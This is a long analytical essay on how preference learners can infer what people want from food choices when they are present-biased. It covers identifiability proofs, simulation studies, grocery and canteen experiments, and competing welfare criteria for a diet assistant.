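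*A new year, a new you* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2019) studied whole diets using grocery records from 3,645 people in Britain who lived alone. The healthiness of one person's shopping varied from month to month about as much as it varied between people. Healthiness peaked in January and declined over the year. Changes in prices, budgets, advertising and weather explained only about a quarter of the variation within each person.

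Cherchye and colleagues tested whether one stable set of preferences could explain everything a person bought at the prices of the time. They compared this with a model in which a "healthy self" and an "unhealthy self" each have stable preferences over their own foods, but their influence on the budget changes. Nearly twice as many people passed the two-self test as the single-preference test, and the two-self model fit better for about two-thirds of the sample. Some of the improvement may come from the model's extra freedom, since the researchers chose the division between healthy and unhealthy foods that best fit each person's purchases. They also acknowledge that other models could explain the purchases. A person whose tastes changed between January and June might show a similar buying pattern.

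This is evidence against a single fixed ranking of foods, but it isn't a test of Peysakhovich's method. The two selves divide a budget, and neither gives up utility to restrain the other. The model also doesn't identify which self's choices the person would endorse.

*Behavioral Analytics for Myopic Agents* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) builds shortsightedness into its model instead of estimating it. Its system for weight-loss programs assumes participants look only one day ahead when they weigh losing weight against eating less and walking more. The system estimates how each participant makes this tradeoff and responds to step goals and counseling, then uses the estimates to decide who gets the limited counseling sessions. In simulations, it cut costs by up to 60% without making the program less effective. But because the one-day horizon is fixed, the system can't tell a participant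 who plans a month ahead from one who doesn't.

Recent work on real consumption still usually assumes that people choose consistently. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialized fiction that models readers as weighing the cost of each episode against the expected value of continuing the story. The study then uses their estimated preferences to work out where paywalls would earn the most. Such a model would treat a reader who meant to stop after one chapter but kept reading as someone who valued the next chapter. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes that households act optimally, but it interprets the learned reward more cautiously, as a compact description of their behavior rather than a "direct psychological measure of household preferences."

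Recent progress on joint inference with real people has come from tasks that don't involve food. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) estimated both people's goals and how far ahead they planned, which could vary from moment to moment. They used data from 52 people in a simulated street-crossing task and 47 in a driving task. Allowing for limited foresight raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 55% to 65% in the street-crossing task and from 63% to 72% in the driving task. The inferred reward was consistent with the one a standard learner had found, so the method improved predictions of what people did without revising the estimate of what they wanted. Limited foresight also differs from present bias, because someone can foresee that a pastry will spoil dinner and still eat it.

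According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that model people's biases, including the one by Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed over time. A dieter who is gradually learning to walk past the bakery breaks that assumption. If a preference learner pools this month's choices with last year's, it will overestimate how strongly the pastries still tempt the dieter.

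## What choices alone cannot show, and what dietary data can test

Someone who takes the pastry 73 times in 100 may be giving in to temptation or may like pastries more. This is an identifiability problem, because no number of further choices of the same kind would show which explanation is right. A preference learner needs a different kind of data or an assumption about the person.

### Three unknowns and one equation

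Let *a* be the pastry's advantage over fruit in immediate pleasure, and *b* its advantage in later effects. In the running example, *a* is 4 and *b* is −6. With the food at hand, the pastry leads by a + βb. The learner can work out from the 73 pastries that this lead is about 1, but the choices contain no other information:

a + βb = 1

One equation can't determine three unknowns. The person in the example, with a = 4, b = −6 and β = 0.5, satisfies it, but so does a person with a = 4, b = −3 and β = 1, who has no present bias and suffers less afterward. When later feelings count in full, the pastry's value minus the fruit's is a + b, which is −2 for the present-biased person and +1 for the consistent one.

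Choices made in advance give another equation. While both foods are still days away, β applies to all of their effects, so the pastry's advantage is β(a + b). For the present-biased person this is −1, and they order the pastry about 27 times in 100. The consistent person would order it 73 times in 100, just as they do at the table. An advance share of 27 in 100 therefore rules out the consistent person. It also shows that a + b is negative, because β is positive.

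The size of the loss remains unknown, because other combinations fit both sets of choices:

| β | a | b | Lead at the table | Lead in advance | Overall (a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −6 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −11.25 | 1 | −1 | −1.25 |

For any β below 1, some values of *a* and *b* will match both leads, and the pastry is then worse overall by 1/β. The loss is therefore more than 1, but it could be 4 if β were 0.25. An assistant doesn't need the size of the loss to rank the two foods, but does need it to decide whether fruit is worth an extra dollar or a trip to another shop.

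Outside evidence on any one of the unknowns would be enough to work out the others. The lead at the table minus the lead in advance equals *a*(1 − β), which is 2 here. If taste tests could establish that *a* is 4 on the same scale, β would have to be 0.5. If the same β also applied to the person's other food choices, the learner could reuse it when interpreting those choices.

### What has to stay the same

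These calculations assume that people's choices are equally noisy on both dates. If the noise scale were 2 for advance orders, the same 27 pastries in 100 would imply a lead of −2 instead of −1, which changes the size of the estimate but not its sign. The calculations also assume that people get nothing from the act of ordering. Someone who enjoys feeling virtuous, or hopes to impress a researcher, may order fruit they don't want to eat.

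Hunger and taste must stay the same too. Read and van Leeuwen found that hunger at the time of ordering affects what people choose for the following week, so an order placed before lunch and a snack chosen after it aren't comparable. Changes that people can't foresee cause a deeper problem. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021; published in a journal in 2026) comes close to reproducing the Amsterdam snack results with imaginary people who have no present bias.

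On four days in five, these people prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit. On the fifth they feel so full that they prefer the healthy one by 5. Someone who doesn't know which kind of day is coming should order the healthy snack, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If 38% of people are unsure in this way and the rest already know, about 50% order the healthy snack but only 20% take it on the day. About 30% switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. (Strack and Taubinsky put the switchers at 38%, but a fifth of the unsure people keep the healthy snack.)

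The people who switch ordered fruit as insurance against a bad day that usually doesn't come, so they aren't giving in to temptation when they switch. An assistant that held them to their order would leave them worse off than one that let them choose on the day.

A general result by Strack and Taubinsky implies that, when the choice is between two foods, a researcher can rule out that a person is time-consistent only if the person reverses the advance choice every time. The exponential choice rule never produces this reversal, because people who follow it sometimes pick each option. Sadoff and colleagues used that rule to conclude that chance was unlikely to explain the grocery exchanges, so their conclusion depends on assuming that tastes vary in the same way on both dates.

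The proof shows only what is possible, and the insurance explanation requires rather particular tastes. In Amsterdam, 15 of the 50 people who had eaten lunch both times took fruit on the day. If the 50 were all alike, insurance could explain an advance order of fruit only if they wanted fruit, on the days they would choose it, more than 2.3 times as strongly as they wanted a snack on the other days. Their hunger was probably similar both times, so something else would have to cause such large swings. Present bias is still the more natural explanation, but the choices alone don't establish this, because it depends on a judgment about which tastes are plausible.

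Unpredictable tastes also make it harder to estimate one person's bias. Strack and Taubinsky note that among the grocery customers, the tendency to switch toward unhealthy food correlated at only 0.2 to 0.33 between two sets of decisions. Stable differences between people would then explain 4 to 11% of the variation. One delivery is a crude measure of a person's self-control, which would lower the correlation even if present bias were stable. Either way, a β estimated from a single delivery would be of little use in predicting the next one.

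Data on whether people choose to commit themselves don't solve the problem, because a present-biased person who is unsure what they will want later has a reason to keep their options open, while other people may accept a commitment without much thought.

Strack and Taubinsky recommend asking for prices instead. On both dates, the researcher asks how much money, payable well after the meal, the person would give up to get the food they prefer. If the person is time-consistent, the advance price equals the average price on the day, however much their hunger varies. Suppose that, when asked in advance, someone would give up $1 for the healthy snack. On the day, they would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack four times in five, and $5 for the healthy one one time in five. On average, they would give up only 20 cents for the healthy snack on the day, rather than $1, so this person is inconsistent.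 The method assumes that hunger doesn't change what later money is worth to people, which seems reasonable for small sums.

Prices would also reveal the size of the pastry's disadvantage. Suppose a dollar of later money is worth one unit of pleasure. In advance, β shrinks the value of the food and the money equally, so the amount the person would give up for fruit equals the pastry's disadvantage. That amount is $2 if their β is 0.5 and $1.25 if it is 0.8.

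### Simple explanations that fit too well

The β-δ model limits the possible answers by assuming that people make one particular kind of mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner without such an assumption can't infer people's preferences by considering every combination of goals and ways of deciding and picking the simplest one that fits their behavior.

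They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases. They assume the learner already knows exactly what the person does in every situation. Even then, every reward function fits the behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behavior.

Take someone who eats a pastry every afternoon. Three odd explanations fit perfectly:

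- The person wants nothing and is acting out a fixed routine.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Every explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. The three odd explanations add only a few lines to that program, so they are among the simplest available. Simplicity also can't separate a sensible explanation from one in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible, because adding two minus signs converts one into the other.

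It is less clear whether a sensible explanation would be longer than the odd ones. Mindermann and Armstrong think it would, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. They add that people disagree about what counts as a bias, and that the same person may change their mind. But they offer this only as a conjecture, and a good objection is that a sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior, if people really do pursue their goals imperfectly. A similar argument would also count against relying on simplicity in physics, since one could describe the universe as a complete list of events plus laws that do nothing, yet physicists still find simplicity useful.

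The mirror image remains a problem even if the conjecture is false. Physicists can accept two descriptions that predict the same events, but an assistant can't, because acting on one of them would mean buying the food its user likes least.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation. The pastry example relies on such an assumption. Advance orders are also behavior, so they show that the pastry is worse overall only if the learner already treats β as a bias and counts later feelings in full.

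### When the learner already knows the bias

Even exact knowledge of a person's bias may not be enough to infer what they want. Skalse and Abate consider a learner that is given the way the person discounts the future, the amount of noise in their choices, and unlimited data on their behavior. They assume that every sequence of choices ends within a fixed number of steps. They prove that in nearly all such settings, a different reward function would produce identical behavior but make a different course of action best for a consistent person. The proof requires only that the observed person and the consistent one give different weights to the next step relative to the present.

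In their example, joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, and the benefits afterward are worth 30. The person multiplies the value of anything *t* steps away by 1/(1 + t). Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. If their choices follow the exponential rule with a noise scale of 1, they join 73% of the time and exercise 27% of the times they join.

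Different preferences can produce the same behavior. Suppose another person gets 1 unit of pleasure from joining, perhaps because it feels like a fresh start, while exercising gives them 1 unit of displeasure and no benefits. For this person too, joining comes out ahead by 1 and exercising comes out behind by 1, so the two people behave identically. But with everything counted in full, the original person would gain 13 by joining and exercising, while the other should join and never exercise. A shopper who buys vegetables and lets them rot could be like either person. They may find cooking worthwhile but hard to face on a weekday evening, or they may simply have enjoyed buying the vegetables.

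A binding decision about exercise, made one step ahead, would tell these two people apart. The original person would favor exercising by 2, and the other would favor not exercising by 0.5. However, the theorem also applies to the larger problem that includes this decision, so other explanations would remain, such as that someone might enjoy making resolutions.

### How far modest assumptions go

Many of the explanations that cause trouble in these proofs are implausible, such as the idea that people want the opposite of everything they do. A natural reply is that a few modest assumptions about people are enough, in practice, to infer what they want.

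*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on simulated walkers in small grids with seven good or bad squares. Some walkers were naive or sophisticated about temptation, while others were shortsighted or misjudged risks. The program used a neural network to learn how the walkers planned, without assuming a particular bias. This method still required assuming that walkers planned the same way across similar grids, and that either they were close to optimal or their goals were known in some of the grids.

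The researchers then measured how much of the available reward an assistant could collect by pursuing the inferred goals. The average was 67% when the program treated the walkers as optimal and 80% when it treated them as optimal apart from random noise. It was 86% when the program learned how they planned, starting from near-optimal planning, and 90% when it was given some of their goals.

Nearly all of the 86% depended on the assumption that the walkers were close to optimal. Without that assumption, the score fell to 3%, although the program predicted behavior better. For naive walkers, removing the assumption raised the share of moves it predicted in new grids from 62% to 71%, but lowered the share of reward from 88% to 3%. A developer who compared the two versions only by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one with 3% of the reward.

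Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, because the neural network's errors reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. For naive walkers without random noise, an exact planner that wrongly assumed they were optimal scored 96%, higher than any version that learned the biases. The researchers suggest that assuming optimality works when walkers eventually reach the best square.

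Diet is a harder case because the pastry eater usually ends up with the worse food. Assuming that people are close to optimal would favor the wrong answer, β = 1, over β = 0.5. Knowing some of the person's goals would help more, as in the example where taste tests established *a*. But the person would also need the same bias in other choices, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

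Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) report more encouraging results in *Human irrationality*, also from simulations. A learner that treated people's systematic biases as random noise could do worse than one that ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. But a learner that assumed the right type of bias did better than one that assumed noise, even when the assumed strength of the bias was not exactly right.

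With the right model, biased behavior could be more informative than rational behavior. In one example, a driver who plans far ahead drives the same way whether they like to go fast or slow. A shortsighted driver starts to overtake only if they like to go fast, so the mistake reveals their preference. Beth's detour around the donut store was informative for a similar reason.

These findings don't contradict Skalse and Abate. In Chan and colleagues' basic simulations, the learner considered only 64 possible sets of goals, and the true one was always among them. With so few candidates, the learner can use behavior to identify goals that it couldn't identify among all possible goals. To study a real person, researchers have to draw up the list, and it may not include the person's true goals.

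### Designing a dietary test

Simulations can't show whether assumptions about bias hold for real people. Chan and colleagues used them because researchers have no direct access to a real person's goals. People's answers about what they want may also be biased, so a learner could match those answers and still be wrong without anyone noticing.

Dietary data can partly solve this problem because the same person can choose between the same foods under different conditions. Suppose researchers follow a canteen's regular customers for two months. On some days, each person picks a lunch and eats it immediately. On other days, they order several days ahead and choose again at lunchtime, and the canteen serves one of the two choices at random, so either choice could determine what they eat. The researchers sometimes offer to lock in the advance order. A few days after a meal, when the person isn't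 hungry, the researchers ask whether an assistant should order the same thing again. They also record the menu, the person's hunger at each choice, and any news that might have changed the person's plans.

Researchers would train a learner on the immediate choices, then test it on new immediate choices and on the advance choices, commitments and later endorsements that they had held back. One suitable score is the average of −ln(p) (lower is better), where *p* is the probability the learner gave to what the person did.

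The pastry eater shows why all these tests matter. A learner that assumes consistent choice would score about 0.58 on new immediate choices, the best possible result (lower is better). For advance orders, it would still expect 73 pastries in 100 when the true number is 27. Its score there would be about 1.04, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each food a 50% chance.

A learner that allows for present bias cannot infer β from this person's immediate choices alone. The researchers should therefore give it every kind of data for some participants, and only immediate choices for the people it must make predictions about. It might learn that people tend to order fewer pastries than they eat, and apply this to someone whose orders it doesn't have.

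The learner should also be tested against a simple rule that adjusts everyone's forecast by the average shift for each food. If its predictions are no better than the rule's, it may have learned which foods are tempting without learning who is tempted by them.

Each type of held-back data would test something different. Advance choices are probably the best single test, because they have consequences and don't depend on memory. Commitment decisions mainly test whether the learner correctly models how well people foresee their own behavior. Later endorsement is the most direct evidence of approval, but people may defend what they ate or give the answer they think the researcher wants. A learner that improved on both advance choices and endorsement would be more convincing than one that improved on either alone, because the two tests have different weaknesses.

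Researchers could also train the learner on purchases, but buying groceries is partly an advance choice. Someone who buys carrots on Saturday may eat chips on Tuesday. A learner trained on receipts might predict advance orders well without modeling temptation, and fail to predict what people eat. To detect this, researchers would need a record of meals as well as purchases.

### Data that could support the test

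The grocery experiments by Sadoff and colleagues come closest to this design. The same customers made advance choices, immediate choices and commitment decisions. The researchers evaluated commitment using separate measures of utility based on advance choices, immediate choices and "unambiguous" ones. But they were comparing policies, not testing whether a learner could recover people's orders from what they chose at the door. Most customers also had only one chance to make exchanges before the commitment offer, which provides little evidence about any one person.

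Other studies have some of the data the test needs. The Bavarian canteen study has advance choices, immediate choices and commitment decisions for whole meals, but from only 73 students. The Amsterdam experiment varied hunger, but each person chose just one snack on each date. Brownback and colleagues have receipts, food diaries and a measure of present focus for the same shoppers. Researchers could train a learner on the receipts and check whether the people it classifies as present-biased also score high on that measure. This would be a useful check because Brownback and colleagues describe the measure as highly predictive of food choice, even though it comes from decisions about money.

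DeJarnette (2020) has posted the data, analysis code and instructions for *Temptation over Time*, a study of food choice. A research summary from MSI, a marketing research institute, describes a much larger dataset that combines household purchases, what shops sold, the nutrients in each product and surveys of shoppers' knowledge of nutrition. This dataset would help a learner work out which options people had. However, knowing that a food is healthy is different from ordering it in advance or approving of it later.

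The main gap is that none of these studies appears to have asked people afterward whether they would want the same food again. The learners haven't been tested on the rest of the test either. Evans and colleagues compared their program with human judges. Peysakhovich, Shah and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues used simulated people. A grocery company that takes orders days ahead and allows late changes would have much of the necessary data, and may have run a similar test privately.

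Researchers could start with the American grocery deliveries, although simple rules would be hard to outperform. Guessing that customers had first ordered the same balance of produce and snacks that they ended up with would be right for 362 of the 474 orders without a commitment option, or 76%. Of the other 112 orders, 96 (86%) shifted toward snacks, so always guessing that direction would usually be right. To do better, a learner would have to predict which customers changed the balance of their orders.

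## Which of a person's conflicting preferences to serve

Suppose a preference learner correctly predicts that the pastry eater will order the pastry 27 times in 100 when choosing days ahead, and take it 73 times in 100 when both foods are on the table. An assistant that uses these forecasts still has to choose between a pastry and a piece of fruit for Friday's delivery, and improving the forecasts can't settle that choice because both forecasts are already correct.

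Many economists would send the fruit. As Sadoff and colleagues explain, economists usually measure welfare by the preferences people have when temptation is absent, and treat departures from them as mistakes. They add that this practice is "simply tradition". The argument behind it has four steps:

1. When someone chooses fruit in advance and a pastry on the day, one of the choices is a mistake.
2. People judge better at a distance from the food, so the mistake is the pastry.
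3. The plan to eat fruit is the person's own, and not something that other people have pressed on them.
4. Anyone who acts for another person should serve that person's real preferences, not their mistakes.

### Whether a lapse is a mistake

Some choices are clearly mistakes. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know the traffic comes from the right. They define a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood their options when making it and chooses differently when they understand them. A shopper who buys sweetened yogurt because they misread the label has made this kind of mistake.

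The pastry eater knows how both foods taste and that the pastry will spoil dinner, so their choice would be a mistake by this definition only if craving distorted their view of the consequences. Bernheim and Rangel think this happens in drug addiction, where repeated use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward whenever the person encounters cues linked to the drug. Evidence about drugs doesn't establish that craving a pastry has a similar effect.

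Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child isn't mistaken in wanting something that really is pleasant. They accept that people err when they overpay for identical electricity, because price alone determines which tariff is better, whatever the customer thinks. There is no similar standard for ranking an apple and a Mars bar, so calling the choice of a Mars bar a mistake can make interfering with a person's preferences look like correcting a miscalculation.

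### Whether distance improves judgment

In the β-δ model, choosing in advance has a clear advantage, because the person ranks the foods as they would if every feeling counted in full. From Monday through Thursday, they also prefer fruit for Friday, and they prefer the pastry only at Friday lunch.

But this supports choosing the fruit only if later feelings should count in full, which the model doesn't establish. Bernheim and Rangel give an argument for each side. An advance choice may be better because it doesn't trigger the processes behind lapses of self-control. On the other hand, people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and overthink it when they plan. For example, someone who orders a plain salad three weeks before a friend's wedding may overlook how much they would enjoy a richer meal at the celebration.

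An assistant could ask the person which of their choices should count. But as Bernheim and Rangel point out, the person has to answer before Friday lunch, so the answer is another choice made in advance. Asking whether that answer should count raises the same difficulty. Asking afterward isn't neutral either. By Friday afternoon the 6 units of pleasure are over and only the loss of 5 remains, so the person may regret the pastry even if the pleasure was worth more than the loss.

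Advance choices also conflict with one another. In the Amsterdam experiment, people chose less healthy snacks for the following week if they were hungry when they ordered. Infante and colleagues observe that the time of ordering is not a good reason to want a different snack a week later. The choices therefore look inconsistent, but we can't tell from this whether the apple or the Mars bar is the rational choice.

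It is easier to defend the weaker premise that what people choose when they are calm, fed and well informed is useful but fallible evidence of what they want. In that state, they are free of several influences that they would probably not want to decide their diet.

### Serving the choice made with the food at hand

The most direct alternative is to send the pastry. By Friday, the person knows how hungry they are and how the week has gone, which they had to guess when they ordered on Monday. They may also have ordered fruit only in case they felt too full for a pastry. Sadoff and colleagues add a practical reason to take immediate preferences seriously: they determine whether people back out of commitments they are free to undo. If an assistant ignores these preferences and sends fruit, the person may throw it away.

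The objection to serving the immediate choice is that the person at the table gives the spoiled dinner only half its weight when choosing, but will feel all of it a few hours later. Repeated choices like this can lead to an outcome the person never wants. Every day, a smoker may want one more cigarette and also want to have quit by next month. An assistant that always served the immediate choice would keep buying cigarettes indefinitely.

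### Counting only choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel propose favoring none of a person's conflicting preferences. In their framework, fruit is better for a person than a muffin only if the person never chooses the muffin when fruit is available, regardless of conditions such as when the person chooses and how the menu presents the options.

This rule can't rank the pastry and the fruit, because the person picks the fruit in advance and the pastry on the day. But it can rule out some other foods. Suppose a muffin gives 3 units of pleasure now and takes away 4 later. In advance it is worth −0.5, compared with 1.5 for the fruit and 0.5 for the pastry. On the day it is worth 1, compared with 2.5 for the fruit and 3.5 for the pastry. The muffin is worth less than either food both times, so the assistant can stop ordering muffins without settling the dispute about temptation.

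Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule's rankings can't go in a circle, and that no other rule that always respects people's choices can rank more options. But the rule can't help where the preferences conflict, which is where the assistant most needs guidance. It also assumes that people don't choose at random. Under the exponential choice rule, everyone picks the muffin occasionally, and a single such choice would remove the ranking, so in practice an assistant would have to replace "never" in the rule with "rarely".

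To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices that people made while misunderstanding what was on offer. They also consider keeping only decisions that settle a whole plan at once. For a person with present bias who is dividing a budget over time, the best plan is then the one they would pick at the start. This is weak support for advance choices, because it holds only because the person can't choose the whole plan later, after consuming part of the budget.

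### Doing without a hidden consistent self

Economists who treat lapses as mistakes often try to work out what a person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification" and argue that it assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

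"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter. It then imagines SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Unless some rule determines how much pleasure a given amount of health is worth, these facts may not settle which is better. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. Joe may therefore have no true preference between cake and fruit for anyone to discover.

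Two-system models like Peysakhovich's have a problem because they treat the reflective system's reward as the person's true utility. Infante and colleagues point out that the reflective system evolved later than the automatic system. It may mainly support the automatic system, and may not be able to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It can rely on structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. A dieter's choice of a pastry can conflict with their other preferences even if there is no perfect reasoner inside them. But the dieter could remove the conflict by giving up either the pastry or the diet, so consistency alone doesn't favor the diet.

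The cafeteria example also differs from temptation in that Joe has no opinion about being swayed by the position of the cake, while many dieters object strongly to being swayed by pastries. Their objection is evidence about what they want, and it doesn't depend on a hidden self.

Infante and colleagues suggest two approaches. The first is to turn people's choices into a consistent set of preferences because a decision requires one, without claiming to have found what they really want. They compare this to an economist who must record one home for a worker with two addresses. The second, which Sugden proposed in earlier work, is to judge an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people to choose. An assistant following the second approach would have both foods delivered and let the user decide at lunch. That works when both are cheap, but an assistant that has a limited budget or can show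 only one dish first still has to favor one.

### What the grocery customers gained and lost

The grocery deliveries in Chicago and Los Angeles illustrate how much the choice of criterion matters. Customers changed 203 of 474 orders when the food arrived. Sadoff and colleagues estimated whether each change made the customer better or worse off. For each order, they estimated how much the customer valued four features of a food: whether it was a fruit or vegetable, and its fat, carbohydrate and protein content.

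Three measures of utility estimate how much a customer values different foods. Advance utility uses the values that best explain the customer's original order, and immediate utility uses those that best explain what the customer had after any exchanges. Unambiguous utility uses only the foods that the customer chose both times or left out both times.

Suppose a customer can have two of four foods: an apple, a pepper, chips and cake. They order the apple and the pepper, then swap the pepper for the chips. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks the apple above the cake but can't compare the pepper with the chips. Unambiguous utility ranks the pepper above the chips, because the customer chose a fruit and refused a sweet both times, which suggests that they value produce. The swap therefore counts as a loss.

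The median change lowered the order's value by 4.4% when measured by advance utility and raised it by 5.5% when measured by immediate utility. By unambiguous utility, the median effect was close to zero, and 102 of the 203 changes were losses. The percentages mean little, because choices reveal only differences in utility, and a percentage requires a total. Classifying a change as a gain or a loss avoids this problem, since customers always exchanged one item for another. When the researchers considered only the balance between produce and snacks, the median effect was a loss of about 0.2 of a food out of ten by advance preferences and a gain of about the same size by immediate ones.

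All three measures gave the same result for two-thirds of the changed orders, with 69 losses and 66 gains. The advance and immediate measures disagreed about the other 68, and by unambiguous utility, half of those were gains and half were losses. Some of the agreement is built in, because most of the items in an order stayed the same, so all three estimates used much of the same data. A change can be a gain even by advance utility because that measure reflects the whole order. For example, someone who ordered mostly snacks and one pepper might gain by swapping the pepper for Doritos.

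### Comparing policies for the same customers

Sadoff and colleagues then simulated three policies. One lets customers commit to their order. Another makes every customer keep their order. The third, a tailored mandate, makes customers keep their order only where the exchange was a loss as measured by unambiguous utility. The table shows the share of all 474 orders for which each policy would leave the customer better or worse off than being free to make exchanges.

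| Policy | Orders affected | Better / worse, advance utility | Better / worse, immediate utility | Better / worse, unambiguous utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer commitment | 18.4% | 12.5% / 5.9% | 7.2% / 11.2% | 9.7% / 8.7% |
| Require advance choice | 42.8% | 28.7% / 14.1% | 14.8% / 28.1% | 21.5% / 21.3% |
| Tailored mandate | 21.5% | 21.3% / 0.2% | 14.6% / 7.0% | 21.5% / 0% |

Requiring everyone to keep their order would change diets the most, with about 3% more fruits and vegetables and 6% fewer sweets. But it would make between 14% and 28% of orders worse for the customer, depending on the measure. An assistant that always served the advance choice would have the same problem. The tailored mandate would achieve roughly half the change in diet and do far less harm, even when harm is measured by immediate utility.

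The results probably overstate how well the tailored mandate would work. The mandate selects orders by unambiguous utility, so by that measure it can't make anyone worse off. It also uses what each customer did at the door, which a real assistant would have to predict. Prediction would be difficult because in Los Angeles, 29 of 51 customers who had kept their first order changed their second when they again had no option to commit. The estimates for individual customers are rough too, since each comes from one choice of about ten foods out of 20. For 14% of the changed orders, the estimated advance utility of the customer's own original order was negative.

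Both mandates are also paternalistic: they override or steer people's choices for their own good without being asked to. This is a problem for the fourth step of the argument for advance choices. Infante and colleagues discuss the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who accepts purified preferences as a way to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudges, which influence people by changing how their options appear. In work with Brynn Welch, Hausman argues that influencing people by means other than rational persuasion reduces their control over their own decisions. An assistant could therefore be right about what is best for its user and still not be entitled to enforce it. Holding a user to Monday's order is not paternalistic in this sense if the user asked for it, even if they complain on Friday.

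### Wanting to want the fruit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which concern which desires to have or act on. An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. When craving leads the addict to take the drug, Frankfurt calls the addict a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". On this view, an assistant should serve the desires that its user endorses, no matter when those desires are strongest.

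Two people with the same consumption records can differ in whether they endorse their desires. Both eat a pastry most afternoons, but one is happy to be someone who enjoys pastries and the other wishes the craving would go away. A planned choice isn't always the one to serve either, because a person may not endorse the desire behind the plan. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She goes to work every day and intends to go tomorrow, but she doesn't endorse the desire behind those plans. A dieter can likewise plan to keep dieting without endorsing the desire behind the diet.

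Brown applies Frankfurt's idea to recommenders. A user might watch a video for twelve seconds because they enjoy such videos, because it merely caught their eye, because they hated it, or because they had stopped scrolling to talk to their spouse. A system that learns only from viewing time can't distinguish these cases, so Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design. That conclusion probably goes too far for food, where intentions and behavior correlate moderately, so behavior is at least weak evidence of what people endorse.

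People sometimes act on second-order desires when they have the means. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which participants could set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. With no reward for doing so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

One difficulty with Frankfurt's approach is that people can have doubts about their second-order desires too. Someone may want to stop craving pastries and also wish they cared less about their diet. Asking which of these desires they endorse leads to the same regress as asking which of their choices should count. Second-order desires can also change in response to the system that is trying to learn them. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realized she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify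 recommended to her. Brown regards this as a gain in self-knowledge, but warns that users can draw false conclusions when they don't know why they are seeing something. A user whose app fills with diet plans might conclude that they eat badly, even if the app chose the plans because of their age.

### When the intention comes from outside

Other people always influence a person's intentions, which the theory of planned behavior takes into account. That influence alone can't disqualify a wish, or nobody could truly want to keep kosher or to give up meat as their friends did. Brown argues that people understand themselves partly through the advice of others. A better test is whether the person would stand by the wish after recognizing where it came from.

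The Los Angeles customers rated how much they liked each food and how often they felt they should eat it. In a model that also accounted for nutrients and shelf life, being a fruit or vegetable had a weight of 1.71 in the "should" ratings and 0.97 in the liking ratings. Both ratings therefore favored fruits and vegetables, but the "should" ratings favored them more strongly. If lapses happened mainly when people tried to follow other people's ideals, this difference should be larger among customers who changed their orders. Among customers who rated every food, the weight was 48% lower for liking than for "should" in the group that changed their orders, and 39% lower in the group that kept them. (The paper's text describes the difference as smaller among customers who changed their orders, but its published estimates contradict this.) Chance could explain the difference between the two percentages.

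Diet culture, which treats thinness as a sign of health and virtue, makes it harder to decide which preference to serve. Someone may sincerely plan to skip lunch every day because relatives comment on their weight. They might drop the plan if the comments stopped, or they might by now value thinness themselves.

Eating disorders are the hardest case. A person with anorexia may plan very small meals days ahead, stick to them, approve of them afterward and want to be someone who never feels hungry. If they eat an unplanned sandwich, they may see it as a failure, even though it may be the healthiest thing they do all day. An assistant that served their advance choices or their second-order desires would help them starve. Counting only choices that agree with each other wouldn't protect them if they consistently restrict food.

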